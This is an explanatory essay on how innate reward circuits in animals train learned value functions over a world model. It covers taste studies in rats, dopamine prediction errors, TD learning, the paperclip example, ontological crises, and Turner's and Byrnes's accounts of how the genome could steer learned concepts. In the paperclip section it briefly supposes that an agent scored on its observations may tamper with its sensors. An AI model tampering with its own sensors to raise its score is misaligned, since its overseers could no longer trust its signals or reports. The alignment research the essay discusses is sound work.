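# From innate reward circuits to learned value functions over a world model

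## Reward, value and world models: the terms needed

Animals start life with neural circuits that respond to certain inputs, such as a sweet taste or damage to the skin, by producing an internal signal of reward or punishment. An animal later learns to judge things to which those circuits do not respond, such as a place where food once turned up or a sound that came before pain. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers commonly describe the inborn signal as training these learned judgements. Artificial agents can work the same way, except that designers, not evolution, set the original signal.

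Researchers have traced much of the machinery behind a rat's response to sugar. Nerves from the mouth carry taste signals to the nucleus of the solitary tract, a relay low in the brainstem that also controls swallowing and salivation reflexes, according to *Neural Mechanisms and Alterations of Sweet Sensing* (2025). The rat licks rhythmically and swallows. If it tastes bitter quinine instead, it gapes, shakes its head and rubs its chin. In the 1970s, the physiologists Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren developed a way to record these reactions. They delivered tiny volumes of liquid through a tube into the front of the rat's mouth and reviewed the videotape frame by frame. They then repeated the test on decerebrate rats, in which surgery had cut the brainstem off from the forebrain. Grill recalls in *Ingestive Classics* (2014) that these animals no longer looked for food, but their reactions to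 tastes matched those of intact rats.

The brainstem circuit's response also depends on the state of the body. Grill and Norgren (1978), in *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness*, found that hungry decerebrate rats swallowed a taste they had rejected when full. But these rats did not learn to reject a taste that was followed by sickness. When the experimenters repeatedly followed a new taste with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes sickness, intact rats came to reject the taste, but decerebrate rats kept swallowing it.

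A taste that makes a rat lick can teach it something only if the taste also affects the parts of the brain that change with experience. The best-studied way this happens is through dopamine, a chemical messenger. In *Dopamine activity encodes the changing valence of the same stimulus*, Loh, Hurh and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, while rats with no experience of either taste received sugar or quinine. Sugar produced the higher dopamine response, and the difference separated the two tastes fairly well on single trials, with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

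An **innate reward circuit** is a genetically specified circuit that maps certain sensory and bodily inputs to an internal reward signal, called **primary reward**. In a machine, primary reward is the signal the designers fixed in advance.

After some days of meals from the same feeder, the rat becomes excited when it sees the feeder. No gene specifies feeders, so some part of the rat has learned to treat this one as a good sign. Dopamine recordings in mice show a matching change. In *Modulation of accumbens dopamine by MCH neurons during learning and consummatory behavior* (2026), mice heard a sound before each food pellet arrived. Early in training, dopamine surged just before a mouse began to eat but did not respond to the sound. After repeated pairings, the sound produced a strong surge and the pellet a smaller one.

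### Reward, value and utility

The **reward function** is the rule that assigns primary reward to what happens. In the rat, it is the function that the innate reward circuits compute. They give a positive signal when a hungry rat tastes sugar, but none when it sees a metal feeder. Textbook reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, places this function outside the agent, which receives reward the way a video game player receives a score. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, object that animals receive no such score from their environment. They argue that the taste of an apple is a sensory observation like any other, and the animal itself has to work out what it is worth.

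A **reward model** is a learned function that predicts the immediate reward of a state. It is useful for evaluating situations that have not happened. When a rat imagines sugar on its tongue, its taste nerves send no signal, but a reward model can still predict the reward that the real taste would bring. An accurate reward model gives zero for the sight of the feeder, because looking at the feeder provides no food.

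A **value function** is a learned function that predicts the long-run reward from a state. It gives the feeder a high score because sugar usually follows, and it accounts for the rat's excitement.

A **utility function**, a term from decision theory, is a set of numbers that encodes preferences. If a rat always picks sugar water over plain water, and plain water over quinine, then the numbers 3, 2 and 1 describe its choices. These numbers may be only an observer's description, and the rat's brain need not compute them.

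Reward and value can differ in an animal. Grill describes a 1983 experiment, with Pelchat, Rozin and Jacobs, in which rats tasted a new sugar solution and then received lactose that upset the lower gut, a foot shock, or lithium that made them sick. All three groups later avoided the sugar to a similar degree, but only the lithium group gaped at it as if it were quinine. When the sugar reached the other rats' mouths, they licked and swallowed like rats with no bad experience. A natural reading is that these rats found the taste as rewarding as before but now expected drinking it to have bad consequences.

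The standard textbook definition of value is

V(s) = E[ rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + … | sₜ = s ]

Here s is a state and sₜ is the state at time t. The symbol rₜ₊₁ is the reward one step later, rₜ₊₂ is the reward two steps later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the expected value, an average over everything that might follow, weighted by probability given how the agent tends to behave. The bar means "given that", so the average is for an agent in state s at time t.

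Suppose the rat sees the feeder, takes one step to reach it, and on the next step tastes sugar worth a reward of 1. If γ is 0.9 and no other reward follows, standing at the feeder has a value of 1, and seeing it from across the cage has a value of 0.9.

The **reward prediction error** is the difference between the reward that the agent predicted and the reward, or better prediction, that followed:

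δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The symbol δ (delta) is the error, V(sₜ) is the value the agent assigned to the state it just left, and V(sₜ₊₁) is the value of the state it has entered. For a rat that has learned nothing, every V is zero, so the first taste of sugar gives an error of 1. For the trained rat, the taste gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, because the rat fully expected it. The positive error now occurs when the feeder comes into view. If the rat could not have foreseen the feeder's appearance, the previous state had a value of about zero, and the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81. If the feeder turns out to be empty, the error is −1. Learning algorithms use these errors to correct the value function, as described in a later section.

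The dopamine recordings from mice fit this arithmetic well, with the surge moving from the pellet to the sound. The fit is looser elsewhere. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025), rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, and their dopamine responses were smaller to the second, predictable cue than to the first, although no reward was involved. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine tracks aversive stimulus duration and prediction but not value or prediction error* (2022) found that dopamine responses to unpleasant loud noise did not track value or prediction error. Dopamine therefore only partly matches the δ defined in the model.

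Writers on this subject often use the terms interchangeably. Millidge (2022), in *AGI will have learnt reward models*, argues that capable artificial agents will have to learn their reward functions, and says openly that the post equivocates between reward and utility. The stated ground is that for any finite utility function one can design a reward function that represents it, and the reverse. Commenters on the post objected. One listed four claims that it seemed to run together:

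- an observer can describe a learning agent's choices with a changing utility function;
- the agent updates its value estimates from experience;
- the agent learns to predict its reward signal;
- someone uses a learned reward model as the reward function for training an agent.

Another commenter argued that AIXI, an idealised agent, has no utility function, because it receives reward through an input channel and learns to predict it. The post treats AIXI as the classic maximiser of a fixed utility function.

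The objection seems right for any question about mechanism. Millidge's equivalence concerns what one function can represent. Whether a learned function can take over from an innate one depends on which functions an agent physically contains and which of them trains which, and the equivalence doesn't settle either. Psychologists also use "reward function" in another sense. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, applies the term to all the numbers a person attaches to outcomes when deciding, including any learned ones. The definitions given here would assign the learned part to a learned function.

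### World models and latent states

A **world model** is a learned model that represents the current situation and predicts what will follow, including under actions that the agent only imagines. Its internal summary of the situation is the **latent state**. Suppose a rat watches someone put food in the next compartment and close the door. The rat may no longer see or smell the food, but its latent state still represents it. If the rat waits by the door or scratches at the wood, it is acting on information that its senses no longer supply.

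Rigoli gives a human example of the predictive part. A person in the kitchen believes that opening the fridge will lead to a chocolate bar with probability 0.9. Beliefs about which state an action leads to from a given state make up what reinforcement learning calls the transition function. The person assigns 0 to the fridge and 10 to the chocolate, so opening the door has an expected worth of 9. The **planner** is the part of an agent that makes such comparisons to find actions whose predicted results score highly.

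A planner needs scores for states that are only predicted. Taste nerves cannot supply these scores, but a reward model or value function that takes latent states as input can. Both are called **learned evaluators**. A learned evaluator depends on the concepts in the world model. Suppose the rat has a single concept, "the feeder", and then discovers that there are two feeders, one with sugar and one with quinine. A score attached to the old concept no longer has a clear meaning. Such a change in a world model's concepts is an **ontology shift**.

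A **visceral prediction** is a learned forecast of one specific bodily reaction, rather than of overall value. For example, the sight of the feeder may make the rat salivate, and a sound that came before a shock may make it flinch. **Revaluation** is a change in how much an outcome or its cue is wanted, after the body's needs or the outcome's worth have changed. A downward change is called **devaluation**. Revaluation can happen while the facts about how to get the outcome stay the same. For example, sugar matters less to the rat after a large meal than before one.

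### Where these functions sit in the brain

Roughly, the hypothalamus and brainstem are mostly innate, and the cortex and striatum mostly learn. *Sugars, Sweet Taste Receptors, and Brain Responses* (2017) traces sweet taste in rodents from the first brainstem relay to a second, the parabrachial nucleus. One path then leads to the thalamus and cortex, and another to the amygdala and hypothalamus. Tokita, Armstrong and colleagues (2014) gave mice seven tastes and found that activity in the parabrachial nucleus differed most between sweet and bitter (*Activation of lateral hypothalamus-projecting parabrachial neurons by intraorally delivered gustatory stimuli*). According to Juechems and Summerfield, the hypothalamus signals needs such as hunger to systems that respond to reward, including the dopamine neurons of the midbrain. The cortex learns much of the world model, and the striatum, which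 includes the nucleus accumbens, helps attach value and action to it. Vega-Villar, Horvitz and Nicola (2019) attribute the link between a cue and the animal's approach to changes in accumbens synapses (*NMDA receptor-dependent plasticity in the nucleus accumbens connects reward-predictive cues to approach*).

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends a strong version of this division in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. He argues that the cortex learns largely from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem hold the reward function from which all human desires ultimately derive. He counts Randall O'Reilly and other neural network modellers as likely allies. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold instead that the cortex contains inborn specialised modules, and others compare the cortex to a network that evolution has already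 partly trained.

Even the mild version is a simplification, because learned information reaches the supposedly innate regions and the forebrain alters inborn reactions. The MCH neurons in the mouse study, which lie in the hypothalamus, respond from early in training to sounds that predict food. Grill reports that rats with the thalamus intact but nothing above or in front of it reject every taste, including sugar, whereas decerebrate rats, which have less of the brain controlling their reactions, accept some tastes and reject others. In *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026), drugs injected into a forebrain site increased rats' pleasure reactions to sugar. Dopamine responses don't purely reflect an innate circuit either, since Loh and colleagues found that a single pairing of sugar with sickness suppressed the response to sugar's taste.

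### Which rewards are innate in humans

*The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy* (2025) notes that newborns make more facial expressions associated with liking when they taste sugar solution than when they taste water or something bitter. Evidence from infants with anencephaly, who lack most of the forebrain, suggests that the human brainstem alone can produce simple reactions of this kind, according to *Can they Feel?* (2018).

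Rigoli lists only food, water and sexual partners as outcomes that scholars accept as innately good for virtually everyone, and only painful stimuli as innately bad. The psychologist Abraham Maslow also included safety, love and belonging, self-esteem, intellectual stimulation, beauty and order, and the fulfilment of one's talents. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan proposed competence, relatedness and autonomy.

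Rigoli finds evidence for at least two groups of candidate innate rewards beyond bodily need, social and cognitive. For the social group, the evidence is that very young children in every culture researchers have examined help others without prompting and seek bonding, shared attention and collaboration with adults. For the cognitive group, it is that very young children pursue novelty and surprise when they have nothing else to gain. This is weaker evidence that a reward is innate than a newborn's facial reaction to a first taste of sugar, because toddlers have had many months to learn that adults bring food and comfort. Other support for the social group comes from Byrnes, who points to small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and social behavior, much as others control aggression, and expects the same in humans. Designers of artificial agents have borrowed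 the idea of cognitive rewards by adding an exploration bonus to the reward function, usually on top of an external reward.

The value of an innate reward can differ between people and change over a lifetime. Some people care more for sweetness than others. Addictive drugs produce euphoria in virtually all users, but repeated use changes the nervous system and with it the drug's value. Rigoli claims that experience can alter the value of an innate reward, even dramatically, but is unlikely to erase it. Whether experience can also create new rewards is a separate question.

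## Why a fixed mapping from the senses is not enough

A rat's taste circuits cannot score a meal that the rat only imagines. An innate circuit would have to be much larger to have a score ready for every situation a planner might imagine. Millidge argues for learned reward functions on the grounds that nobody can write such a function in advance for complicated goals.

The argument concerns an agent with a world model and a planner, and runs roughly as follows:

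1. The agent chooses between plans by scoring futures that have not happened.
2. To fix the scores in advance, the designers must write the scoring function before the agent has learned anything, and the function must give consistent scores to whatever the world model later predicts.
3. The function needs a defined input, and there are two candidates: the agent's observations and its latent state.
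4. For complicated goals, neither candidate works.
5. The agent must therefore learn the function, typically from examples of situations paired with scores.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Millidge admits to having no proof of it, and instead tries to write the function for a standard example in AI safety debates, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

### The paperclip test

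Suppose the designers want to score an agent by the number of paperclips that will exist in the far future, anywhere its actions can reach. Suppose first that the scoring function takes observations as input and counts the paperclips in the agent's camera image. The designers would have to know what the images will look like if the agent succeeds on an enormous scale, which they probably don't. The function also fails on a small scale. If the agent puts 1,000 paperclips in a drawer and shuts it, the count drops to zero. The agent loses points whenever it turns away from its paperclips to make more, so its best plan is to keep looking at them.

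The function also works only while the sensors stay the same. If the agent replaces its camera or adds sonar, the function receives inputs for which nobody defined a score. An agent that judges itself by its observations may also have a reason to tamper with its sensors, which a later section covers.

The drawer is a problem only for a function of the current observation. A function of the agent's whole history of observations and actions could keep counting the hidden paperclips, because the history includes the moment when they went into the drawer. But to write such a function, the designers would have to write a world model by hand, with rules about what happens to things out of sight (paperclips stay where they are, people open drawers, steel rusts).

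Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes letting the agent learn the world model and then computing utility from it. Hibbard gives a domestic example. The author's dogs are out of sight, but he believes that they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges from this belief that they are reasonably happy. In symbols, the utility of a history h is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

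where q is the learned model, z is one possible sequence of hidden states, and the sum runs over all such sequences. Suppose the history includes shutting 1,000 paperclips in the drawer, and the model gives a probability of 0.9 that they are still there and 0.1 that someone has melted them down. At one point per paperclip, the expected score is 900. The agent can also change its camera, as long as it learns how the new images relate to the hidden states.

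This is the second candidate, a function of latent states, and it handles the drawer case. The difficulty is now in defining the term u_q, which must identify the paperclips in z, because a learned model's states are not labelled. In a neural network, "paperclip" may be a pattern of activity spread over thousands of units, and nobody knows before training which pattern it will be. Millidge says that the designers of a highly capable agent would need to understand the internal representations of a future superintelligence before it existed.

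Hibbard anticipates this. The designers would describe the objects they care about in text, pictures, sounds or tables of numbers, and the agent would search its learned model for structures that match. At first it would mainly learn about its environment, then it would switch to the utility function the designers intended. If nothing in the model matches the description, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard accepts that the method needs some prior knowledge of the environment, and expects the physical world to be familiar enough.

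Millidge considers a similar scheme, in which designers write the utility function in human concepts and connect it to the agent's states by a mapping. Millidge argues that if the agent learns the mapping from examples, the result is essentially a learned utility function with an extra part. The same seems true of Hibbard's proposal. Some procedure has to generalise from ten photographs of paperclips to a structure in the model, and it may generalise wrongly, for example to small shiny objects.

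### When the agent's concepts change

Even if the designers find the right structure, the agent's concepts may change as it keeps learning. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function refers to temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The old utility function has no meaning until a person or procedure translates it into the terms of the new model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

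An agent can avoid the crisis if its utility depends only on its inputs, since the set of possible inputs stays the same when its theories change. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about the world outside the agent, and any reward signal is only a proxy for that world.

De Blanc's alternative is to keep the old utility function and build a map from new states to old ones. For each new state s, the map φ gives the probability that s corresponds to each old state s′. The new utility is then an average of old utilities:

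U_new(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) · U_old(s′)

To find φ, a program adjusts two maps between the old and new models, one in each direction, until each model can imitate the other as closely as possible. The program translates a state of the new model into the old model's terms, uses the old model to predict the effect of a movement, and translates the prediction back. The result should resemble the new model's own prediction. The two models' predictions of what the agent will sense should also match.

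De Blanc tried this on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle cell about equally between the two old middle cells. The right-hand end kept a utility of 1 and every other cell got 0, as most people would expect.

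The example is easy because the right-hand end has a distinctive sensation, so a function of observations would have identified it too. If the goal had been the second cell from the left, the same map would give a score of 1 to the new second cell and about 0.5 to the middle one, and it isn't obvious that standing in the middle should count as half a success. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it applies only to one class of simple models and takes too much computation for large ones. The corridor example shows that a fixed goal can sometimes be carried over to new concepts, but it gives little reason to expect this after a change like the one from atoms to quantum states.

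### The genome has the same problem

*Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022) argues that evolution faces a problem similar to the one AI designers face. An engineer who wants an AI to value trees can't say before training which of its circuits will represent trees. Likewise, a person's concept of death forms during life, probably at no predictable place in the brain, so the genome cannot specify a circuit that triggers fear whenever the person thinks about death. Turner draws the same conclusion about thoughts of one's family, being cheated, or someone else's higher status.

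An innate circuit could connect to a concept if the concept formed in roughly the same place in everyone. Turner's counterexample is people who are blind from birth. Their brain functions are laid out very differently, so a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept "person" would probably not connect to it. Yet blind people care about others as much as anyone does, so such a circuit, if it exists, is not what makes people care.

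The obstacle does not apply to inputs that arrive along known nerves. Turner accepts that the genome could connect a detector for cute faces to cells in the retina. Byrnes describes a real example in *Two subsystems* (2026). When a dark shape expands in the upper part of a mouse's view, which often means a bird is attacking, an innate circuit makes the mouse run. Byrnes argues that the circuit cannot use the visual cortex as its detector, because the cortex learns its patterns from experience and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons, if any, will respond to expanding dark shapes. He thinks this is why the brain processes vision in both the cortex and the superior colliculus, a largely innate structure in the midbrain.

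A fixed circuit can compute whether an animal is eating sugar, because sugar activates particular receptors and the signal travels along particular nerves, but there is no such receptor for whether something is good for people. Someone could pay viewers to mark the moments in thousands of videos when people are flourishing, and train part of an AI to predict the marks. That part would be a learned evaluator, and its judgements about situations unlike the videos would depend on how well it generalised.

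Human emotions often depend on concepts of the second sort. In the magazine Asterisk, Adam Marblestone gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires. The shame seems to draw on innate circuitry, but no innate circuit represents scientists. Some process has to connect that circuitry to the concept of a scientist, and Turner's argument rules out only a connection that the genome specifies directly.

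### Bodily signals, crude detectors and examples

One commenter on Turner's post argued that it overlooks how much machinery existed before the cortex evolved. Animals already had systems that controlled hunger, temperature, mating and escape. These systems send the cortex interoceptive signals, which are signals about the state of the body, and the cortex learns to predict them. Evolution could therefore define goals in bodily terms, such as not being hungry, and let the cortex learn which things are food. A later review, which called the post influential but confused, made the same objection. It pointed out that just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off the old bodily fear response.

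Turner agreed that the post should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the genome can reach abstract concepts in this way. The weapon example shows that a learned concept can activate an innate response, but that connection could itself have been learned, so the example doesn't provide the evidence he asked for. The reply's way around Turner's obstacle is plausible, but it depends on the cortex learning to predict the body.

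Other commenters pointed to imprinting. Soon after hatching, a chick becomes attached to whatever large thing keeps moving nearby, usually its mother. The innate detector is crude, so a chick can become attached to a human or a glider instead. Once the chick has learned what its parent looks like, it follows that individual rather than any large moving object. Turner replied that imprinting relies on things the chick can sense directly, so it doesn't show that the genome can locate an abstract concept.

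Crude innate detectors may nonetheless help an infant learn more complex concepts, such as hands and gaze. Marblestone describes a 2012 computational model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, in which an infant starts with an innate detector for one object setting another in motion. A hand is often the cause, so the detector provides labelled examples from which the infant can learn to recognise hands. Because people tend to look at what their hands are doing, the infant can then use an innate face detector to help it learn to judge where someone is looking.

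A more direct challenge came from a commenter who thought that the genome could specify a concept by examples. As a deliberately silly illustration, the genome might encode a few pictures of trees, and the mature brain might search for the neuron that responded most strongly to them. The genome could similarly specify death as something that follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves a creature unable to act. The description would only need to be good enough to select the right concept from those the brain has learned. Another commenter objected that people in different cultures understand death very differently, and that children often have to be told it is bad. The first commenter replied that the important features are the same everywhere, and that people know a dead lion can't kill them, whatever they believe about ghosts.

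Turner thought such mechanisms were possible but unlikely to work in practice. In the post, Turner put the chance that the genome reaches several interesting mental events at about 8%, then at 3%. In October 2024 Turner substantially revised this central claim, raising the estimate to 30% and citing gradient routing, a technique for controlling where in a neural network particular learning happens. If engineers can make a concept form in a chosen region, evolution may have found a way to do so too. No one in the exchange produced an experiment that would settle the probability.

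### A large and varied innate system

Recent maps of brain cells suggest that the innate part of the brain is substantial and complex. Researchers have sorted the neurons of the whole mouse brain into thousands of distinct types according to which genes are active in each cell. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews this work. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum contain most of the neurons but largely repeat the same types. The greatest variety is deep in the brain, in areas that include the hypothalamus, the brainstem and the pallidum.

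Chen and Macosko explain the pattern by dividing the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, can grow by adding copies of the same units, much as engineers enlarge an artificial network. The steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, handles many unrelated tasks that each need their own circuit. Swallowing alone requires dozens of muscles to contract in order while the animal is not breathing in. On their account, the steering subsystem also acts as a reward function with many separate parts. Stimulating specific groups of cells in rodents can produce thirst, itch, nausea or something like the experience of isolation. They also count compassion, social bonding and curiosity as innate drives.

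The cell counts are good evidence that the innate regions are complex. They are weaker evidence about reward, because many of these cells control breathing, swallowing or body temperature, and counting cell types doesn't separate them from cells that generate reward. The interpretation also isn't independent support for Byrnes's similar division of the brain, since Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring it and thank him for help with the writing.

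A complex innate system is also compatible with Turner's argument. A thousand detectors connected to nerves and bodily signals can produce a thousand kinds of reward, and none of them needs access to a learned concept. A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a behaviour-genetic critique of Turner's approach, guessed that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of simplified computer code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. Humans have about 25,000 genes and perhaps 100 trillion connections between neurons. Even if the guesses about lines of code were wrong by a factor of a hundred, most adult desires would have to get their detail from learning.

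### How much the argument establishes

The objection that AIXI is a poor example of an agent with a fixed utility function seems right. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is not given its reward function in advance. It treats every computable reward function as a hypothesis, gives more weight to simpler ones, and revises the weights as rewards arrive. AIXI therefore doesn't illustrate the design Millidge criticises, but it fits the conclusion well, since even this idealised agent has to learn what will be rewarded.

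A fixed utility function is still mathematically possible. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI so that it can maximise other functions of its history of actions and inputs, and proves that an optimal policy exists for any continuous function of this kind. The theorem takes the function as given, so someone trying to write one for paperclips would still have to express facts about distant objects in terms of what the agent senses and does. One commenter on Millidge's post thought that designers could keep a separate objective wrapped around a learning system, with some loss of efficiency. The paperclip test doesn't rule this out, but it suggests that part of that loss would come from having to learn how to connect the objective to the agent's concepts.

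Designers can program the goal directly even for some complex tasks. Millidge accepts that they can do this for chess, where the rules fix both the concepts and the winning condition. They can also handwrite the function that scores imagined positions. The chess computer Deep Blue used one based on the pieces each side had left and some features of their position. The difficulty arises when the agent has to learn its own concepts and the goal depends on them.

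A commenter on Turner's post suggested a possible middle course, in which humans are born with a coarse world model that includes concepts such as "other humans", and all later learning refines that model. Innate rewards could then refer to the coarse concepts, but not to those that exist only in the refinements. Such a reward would survive many ontology shifts, because each new model would come with a map back to the old one, whereas de Blanc had to search for such a map. The commenter did not specify when an agent could learn successfully this way, and offered no evidence that brains do it.

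So the argument makes a strong case that when a goal concerns things the senses do not directly register, and the agent forms its own concepts, some learning has to connect the goal to those concepts. It does not rule out every fixed objective. Hibbard's descriptions, de Blanc's map and the bodily signals in the replies to Turner all keep a fixed element, and each needs a further process to fit that element to what the agent has learned. An innate reward circuit can also stay fixed for life, provided that it only has to respond to what actually happens and a learned evaluator scores what the planner imagines.

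## How a hardwired signal trains a function over the world model

Steven Byrnes has proposed a detailed account, combining standard neuroscience with his own hypotheses, of how an innate reward circuit could train a learned evaluator.

### The first bite of cake

Byrnes supposes that two years ago he ate a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake, and has wanted another ever since. Before that first bite, his cortex had built a world model, mostly by predicting what he would see, hear and feel next. The model included a concept for eating this cake.

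When the cake reaches his tongue, the taste signal splits. One branch leads to the gustatory cortex, in the insula, where the taste becomes an input to the world model. The other feeds innate circuits in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. These circuits combine the taste and texture with the current state of his body, and trigger salivation, the release of certain hormones, and a change in heart rate.

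Other circuits had been predicting these reactions as the fork approached, and their predictions were too weak. Byrnes might have said beforehand that the cake would be delicious, but he distinguishes that opinion from a visceral expectation, which a person can't adjust at will. The brainstem now sends the predicting circuits a signal of what they should have predicted. Those circuits change their connections so that the pattern of activity in the world model just before the bite will produce a stronger prediction next time.

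The genome's rule about tastes has now trained a function over the world model. The function's input is the world model's activity, including the concept of eating prinsesstårta, and its output is a signal such as "prepare to salivate". The next time he lifts a forkful, the concept becomes active and he salivates before any cake touches his tongue.

This gets around the obstacle Turner described. The genome specifies an output, such as salivation, and the brain learns which inputs predict it, so the genome doesn't have to specify which neurons will represent cake. Byrnes compares this to a school report card. Every card has lines for maths and English, but a new teaching assistant has to learn from the professor how to fill them in. Similarly, everyone has a predictor for goosebumps, but there is none for debt.

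Byrnes thinks the brain has hundreds of these functions, perhaps thousands, and calls them thought assessors. Most make visceral predictions. Another predicts whether a thought is good or bad overall, which makes it roughly a value function, and Byrnes thinks long-term planning relies mostly on it. The visceral predictions matter mainly in the last few seconds before the bite.

A commenter objected to tying motivation to how strongly a concept is activated. Vividly imagining a cake probably activates the concept of cake more strongly than finding a cash machine on a map to get money for eggs and milk, but going to the cash machine is more likely to lead to cake. Byrnes replied that people can tell a workable plan from a fantasy, so some signal in the cortex must distinguish them, and the value function can learn early in life that plans are a better sign of reward. In January 2026 he rewrote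 this part of the account and left open what the signal is. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to test because the value function may now use any signal that helps.

### Short-term predictors

In *Intro to brain like AGI safety 4 the short term predictor* (2026), Byrnes describes the basic component with an example from golf. Someone shouts "Fore!", and half a second later a ball hits the player in the face. After enough of these accidents, the player flinches at the shout.

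A short-term predictor has three connections to the rest of the brain. The context is a large collection of signals that might be useful, including latent states such as "I am playing golf". The output is the prediction, which here also serves as the command to flinch. The supervisor arrives afterwards and indicates what the output should have been. In the simplest version, the predictor keeps track of which context signals tend to fire 0.3 seconds before the supervisor does, and strengthens only their connections to the output.

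An innate circuit could also trigger a flinch, much as one makes a mouse run from an expanding dark shape. Such a circuit works from birth, whereas the predictor has to learn from being hit. But the predictor can learn that a particular cave has a low ceiling, which genes could not have encoded. An animal can have both the circuit and the predictor. The predictor also learns faster than an agent that receives only a reward, because the supervisor supplies the correct output, while a reward indicates only how good the outcome was.

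A commenter suggested a mixture of the two designs, a predictor that starts with some useful innate connections and improves on them. Byrnes knew of a possible case in fruit flies, though he would bet against it in humans. He argued that such a mixture would change little, since nearly all the information in the adult predictor would still come from learning.

### Overriding and deferring

A warning of 0.3 seconds is enough for a flinch, but digestion is faster if the gut starts making enzymes minutes before a meal. In Byrnes's model, the predictor can predict further ahead because an innate circuit with two modes feeds its output back into its own supervisory signal.

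In override mode, the innate circuit's output does not depend on the prediction. If food arrives and the gut has too few enzymes, the circuit signals the gut to make more. If the gut has been making enzymes for a long time and no food has come, the circuit signals it to stop. The predictor also receives this signal, uses it as the correct answer, and adjusts its connections.

In deferral mode, the innate circuit has no evidence of its own, so it uses the prediction. The gut makes as many enzymes as predicted, and the predictor receives its own output back as the correct answer. While nothing changes, the error is zero and the predictor learns nothing. The overrides provide the training signal, and the predictor makes the fewest errors if it already outputs the value that the next override will supply, even if that override is many minutes away.

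When the situation changes during deferral, the predictor's output changes too, and the new output can correct the one from a moment earlier before any food or pain has arrived. For example, if a person on the way to lunch finds the restaurant closed, the prediction of food drops at once, and the drop trains the predictor to predict less food in situations like the one just before.

Byrnes applies the same circuit to overall value. In his example, he feels cold, thinks of his sweater and spends thirty seconds walking upstairs to get it. During the walk his brainstem receives no evidence that anything good is happening, but it defers to the positive prediction, so he keeps walking. When he puts the sweater on, the warmth triggers an override.

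An override can also come from a thought. Someone alone in bed can remember a joke and laugh, and laughing is pleasant. Byrnes believes that innate circuits produce laughter in response to a certain mixture of arousal and calm, and that learned predictions can supply both. If so, the innate circuits take some of their inputs from functions they have trained.

Byrnes's most striking example of an override comes from the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. A teacher had Burns stand at the top of a tall ladder and wait. After about fifteen minutes of terror, the fear suddenly disappeared, and he went on to enjoy working near the ceiling of the theatre. Byrnes suggests that an innate circuit eventually shut down the fear reaction because nothing was happening, and that this override retrained the predictors. The story fits the model well, but it is a single anecdote,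 and Byrnes admitted in an earlier version that the explanation felt like speculation.

One commenter pointed out that a predictor trained on its own output can make accurate but useless predictions. If its output rises and falls once every 0.3 seconds, it always matches itself 0.3 seconds later, so the error is zero. Byrnes accepted this, but expected the loop to stay stable because the brain's connections change slowly. He has worked through the circuit only in his head, without simulating it, so its stability is still an assumption.

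### A worked example

Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, is the standard algorithm for passing value backwards along a chain of events. It corrects each state's value by a fraction of the reward prediction error:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α δₜ

The learning rate α (alpha) sets this fraction. Suppose a person arrives at a bakery, sees a cake, then tastes it for a reward of 1. The learning rate is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, and the values of the bakery and of seeing the cake both start at zero. On each visit, the person updates the first value when they see the cake and the second when they taste it.

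| Visit | Error on seeing the cake | New value of bakery | Error on tasting the cake | New value of cake in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

On the first visit, the bakery's value stays at 0 because the sight of cake has no value yet. On the second visit, the sight of cake has a value of 0.5, so the error is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and half of that is added to the bakery's value, raising it to 0.225. On the third visit, the error is 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225 = 0.45, which raises the bakery's value to 0.45. With more visits, the value of the sight of cake approaches 1 and the bakery's value approaches 0.9, so the taste trains the bakery's value even though it never occurs on arrival.

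A value function that stored a separate number for every place would give a new bakery a value of zero. A function over the world model can instead add up the weights of whichever features are active:

V(s) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ(s)

Here xᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the learned weight of that feature. If the world model represents the moment of arrival by the single feature "bakery", that feature now has a weight of 0.45, so a bakery in another town scores 0.45 at first sight. If the old shop also activated the feature "on my street", and the two features shared the credit equally, each has a weight of 0.225 and the new bakery scores only 0.225.

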